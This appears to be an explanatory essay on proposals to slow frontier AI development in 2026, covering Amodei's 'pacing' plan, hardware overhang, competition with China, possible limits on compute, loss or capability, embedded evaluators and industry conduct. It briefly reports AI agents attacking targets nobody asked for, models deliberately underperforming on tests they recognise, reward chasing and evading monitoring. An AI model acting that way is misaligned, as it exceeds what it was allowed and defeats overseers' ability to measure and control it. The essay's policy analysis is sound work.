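Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he asks what developers would have done with the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents, and they weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

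The signatories' answer was that developers and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, while governments prepared to regulate. None of that required a model that could deceive anyone, and much of it is still unfinished. Amodei himself worries about slow institutions in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Six months would not have been enough to finish the rules, since the European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act. But Amodei's objection is much stronger against a pause for technical research than against an early start on the rules.

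### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that in six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

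He also thinks developers could now use the time well, because current models show many of the problems researchers need to study. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in *The Indian Express*, he has in mind running the companies more carefully, improving alignment, testing models for longer, and studying what happens inside them (interpretability). He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

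Models can do some AI safety research themselves. The newsletter Noahpinion describes an Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem in which models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. This was a single project with a measurable score, but nobody could have run it with the models of 2023.

Under Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing", developers would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. More than 1,100 AI company employees had already asked for something similar in July 2026, when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

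People who want a full stop think this is not enough. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. The Council on Foreign Relations had criticised Anthropic's earlier warnings for understating how hard such systems would be to control.

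The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. If the remaining problems resemble the Hugging Face incident, where monitoring was switched off and a warning was not escalated, a year of better engineering could fix many of them. If nobody knows how to control a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, a fixed delay might end with the problem unsolved. A limit that stays in place until researchers have solved a named problem would work better in both cases, though it could last much longer than a year or two.

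### Chips that pile up during a pause

One objection to pausing is that it could create a "hardware overhang". If developers stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they can train a much larger one as soon as the pause ends. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause could therefore backfire by making progress more sudden.

Suppose that each year developers' computing capacity triples, as the world's total did in 2025, and methods become three times as efficient. After a pause of *t* years, a developer could increase the effective compute of its largest run by a factor of (3 × 3)^*t*.

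| Length of pause | Jump from more chips | Jump from more chips and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 81-fold |

After the jump, capability would be no higher than if the pause had never happened. But people would not have had the models in between, which they could have used to find problems while the problems were still small.

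This objection is strongest against a long ban that ends all at once. A short pause hardly creates the problem, and a long one could end with a limit that rises gradually. A ban on larger training runs would also give companies less reason to buy chips, though they would still need many to serve their users. A large overhang already exists. Anthropic could have done a training run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in seven weeks with half of the chips it had at the end of 2025, while most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

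### Slowing down alone

A careful company that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic told investors that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

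So far, companies have survived delays of this size. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic was still among the leaders in November. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

These cases show that a company can wait for weeks or a few months when it has a specific reason, but not that one company could slow down for a year or two. In Gan's model of the race, one company slowing down alone achieved much less than a common rule did.

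### If China doesn't slow down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he shares some of this concern. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead, and that their advantage in computing power depends partly on American export controls.

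Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans could delay by at most 12 months before the two sides drew level. Amodei wants an extra year or two. A slowdown in democratic countries alone could provide that much only if their lead grew, or if Chinese companies also slowed because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

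Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei is asking Congress for three bills: the MATCH Act, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Chinese state media object to this combination. The *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called the first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance. China has reason to distrust a request to slow down from people who also want to cut off its chips. But Amodei's proposal depends on keeping a lead until there is an agreement that both sides can verify, and without export controls that lead might disappear sooner.

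The Toda Peace Institute, which works on international conflict, thinks verification has to include countries outside a coalition of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process for checking frontier AI, using arms control methods that work between states that don't trust each other. That answers the complaint about exclusion, but it would take time and give China a say in rules for American companies, which the current American government would be very unlikely to accept.

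Bengio still has the best reply to Trump, which is that neither country is ready to control such a system. But this won't persuade someone who thinks the risk is small.

### Delayed benefits and protected incumbents

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks developers will solve safety as they solve other engineering problems, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*. Nvidia earns more when developers build faster, but Huang's comparison with engineering deserves an answer. Chipmakers test a design thoroughly before they ship it, because a faulty chip is useless. Mowshowitz notes that Huang becomes much stricter about safety when asked what should happen if developers can't solve the problems. Huang's own standard would therefore support delaying any model that fails its tests.

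If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it also means that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, makes this point. Suppose we count only the benefits of AI over the next 50 years. A one-year delay loses 2% of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing all of them by about two percentage points. The delay would still harm the people who would have been cured in that year. But doctors and researchers could still use existing models while new ones were delayed, so the loss would probably be less than a full year of benefits.

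The remaining objection is that limits would protect today's leading AI companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also points out that Amodei has written a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

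A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up, which is the opposite of what Sacks and Le Pogam fear. But once everyone reached the limit, the leaders could benefit, because they already have the customers and nobody could overtake them with a better model. Expensive audits would also burden small companies more, though lawmakers could reduce that burden by applying the rules only to large developers. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, since an agency that can block a training run could block one for political reasons.

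### What a limit could measure

Many laws on frontier AI are based on the assumption that more pretraining makes models more capable. Caputo (2025) pointed this out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when reasoning models were beginning to weaken that assumption. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers have extra duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. It doesn't forbid anyone from crossing the threshold.

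Training compute is useful for setting a limit because a developer knows roughly how much a run will need before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. But a threshold goes out of date as methods improve. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic's training is more efficient.

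Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only for a limited time. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁵ after about 15 months. If they become three times as efficient each year, the same drop will take about 25 months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would gradually cover more small developers.

In OpenAI's November essay, Jakub Pachocki proposes a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could do something specific they can't do now, such as monitoring models reliably without relying on the models' written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. He doesn't name a number, but the first limit might be just above the range of loss where he expects the next major abilities to appear.

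Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when methods improve. It is also easy to track during training, so a developer could stop when it reached the limit. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, said loss may not be exactly the right measure but is much better than compute alone.

Comparing losses between companies requires the same test text and some way to correct for different tokenizers. Microsoft solved both problems for one model by using OpenAI's text and tokenizer. Its MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies with other tokenizers report bits per byte instead:

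bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and the model has an average loss of 0.90 nats per token. A second model's tokenizer cuts the same file into 225 tokens, and that model has an average loss of 1.00. Both losses convert to 0.32 bits per byte, so the two models predict the file equally well. The companies would still need a shared text that no model had seen in training, and the text OpenAI uses is part of its private codebase.

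Jared Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家 explains that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. He also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. For instance, a company could train a model on less code, which would raise the model's loss on OpenAI's codebase without making it much less capable at other things.

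Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including a capability index such as ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up research. A capability index registers gains from reinforcement learning, but its scores are inexact. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether it exceeded a limit of 155. That range is about as wide as the gap between o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index.

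A limit based on test scores would give companies a reason to make their scores look low rather than high, as they do now. They could lower a score by giving the model poor tools or little time to reason during the test. The model might also deliberately underperform if it recognised the test. Developers can't run most of the tests until they have built the model, so the scores come late.

A record of how much AI research AI systems already do would measure the danger that worries Amodei most. But without a standard method, a company could report a lower figure by describing the same work differently.

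A waiting period avoids the need for a precise score. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and under his proposal a qualified agency could extend it. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow 26. Someone still has to decide what counts as "much stronger" and, because Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, which research is exempt.

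| Limit on | When the developer knows the figure | Main weakness | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Misses better methods | Records of chips and running time |
| Pretraining loss | During the run | Misses reinforcement learning | The model and a secret shared text |
| Capability index | Mostly after training | Imprecise, and easy to score low on purpose | The model, with its best tools |
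| Use in building the next model | From the day the wait begins | Depends on what counts as safety work | Records of what staff and AI agents do |

These limits would work better together than alone. A low compute threshold could determine which training runs need an inspector, and loss and capability tests could then determine which models are delayed.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Most of the evidence about compliance is inside the companies, so Amodei wants each of them to admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with the same kind of access as employees. They would report incidents, check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and help assess training as well as finished models. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate.

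Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators, including METR. Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, and Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's later announcement as allowing at least some form of this.

An inspector with enough access could check a waiting period quite directly, using records of when training ended, which accounts could use the new model, and what they used it for. Anthropic analysed a billion decisions by its agents in a single month, which is more than a few inspectors could read, so they would need software to search the records. They would also have to check that nobody had altered the records.

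Independence is a bigger problem. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's study of the company's research. McCandlish says, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators but shows why they are useful. The study also shows their limits, because the public has to trust an evaluator that can't publish its evidence. A law could give inspectors a right to enter and require them to report violations to an agency, even when the details had to stay secret.

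Scientific American reports that Anthropic has also suggested a global agreement to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Inspectors could count missiles, but a training run is harder to see, and a company could improve a model through better methods without using more chips.

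### Why competitors can't simply agree

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade unreasonably. Anthropic can delay a model by itself without antitrust risk. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their models together, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, because customers would get fewer new products and the companies would be under less pressure to cut prices.

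Good intentions may not protect companies that agree on a limit from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

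The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 gives them political support but not a legal exemption. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

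The signatories promise four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the whole process.

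They also agree to meet regularly to improve safety standards and accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law one day. Mowshowitz reads this as permission for the companies to agree on standards.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The Accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms would allow a company to double its pace of development.

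### Talks with China and bills in Congress

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to even less. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either country to prevent such incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.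 None of this limits how fast either country trains new models, but it gives negotiators a starting point.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argues that the ban would cover AI that people already use. The bill's supporters have the same measurement problem as everyone else, because they have to define a dangerous system before anyone builds one. In November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority.

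The law Amodei outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. The government could block models it considered unsafe. States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the federal rules would remain liable for harm caused by its negligence. These conditions make the plan less convenient for the industry than Sacks's charge suggests.

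No such law exists yet. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What the companies have done since September

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's first essay. Their companies' releases didn't slow down noticeably.

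| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests |
| 1 October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's public IPO filing discloses a delay to pretraining |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
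| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model and put general releases of new frontier models on hold |

Anthropic explained the release of Opus 5.5 by saying that its call for a calmer pace concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. This explanation narrows the promise in Amodei's essay, where he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and made no exception for the current generation. The release itself is weak evidence of bad faith, because Opus 5.5 was presumably almost finished when he wrote the essay.

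In its IPO filing, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

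Anthropic's finances explain some of this. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft of the filing called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business performs. That is about six years of sales at the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion. With these commitments, Anthropic can afford to postpone one model but would struggle to postpone several in a row.

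Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of a frontier model. Delaying internal use matters more for self-improvement than delaying public release.

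Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It accepts that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough to continue. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Embedded evaluators could make that promise much easier to check if Anthropic told them beforehand what would satisfy it and let them publish the answer.
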